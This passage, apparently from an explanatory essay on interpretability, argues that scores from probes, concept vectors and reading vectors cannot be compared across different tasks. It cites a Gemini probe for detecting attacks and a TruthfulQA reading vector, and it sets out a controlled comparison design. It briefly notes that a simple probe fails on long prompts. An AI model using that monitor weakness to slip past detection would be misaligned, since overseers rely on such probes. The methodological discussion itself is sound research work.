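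The probe would get a perfect score and the other two methods would find nothing. All three results would be correct, because the network contains the information but doesn't use it. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the probe was a better version of the concept vector.

Comparing published figures can lead to the same mistake. The selected Gemini probe caught a larger share of short attacks than the share of TruthfulQA questions that Zou and colleagues' reading vector got right. This difference can't show that directions became more reliable between 2023 and 2026, because the tasks were different. The reading vector had to choose among answers to questions designed to mislead, while the probe sorted requests at a cut-off that also raised false alarms.

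A sound comparison would hold everything constant except the method. Researchers would choose one model, one layer and one concept, and learn all the directions from the same labelled examples. They would then measure how well each direction detects the concept in new inputs, how adding or removing the direction changes the model's answers, and how much better it performs than directions learned from shuffled labels. The new inputs should include cases unlike the training examples. Even results for the same probe are comparable only if the prompts are similar, as the simplest Gemini probe's failure on long prompts showed.
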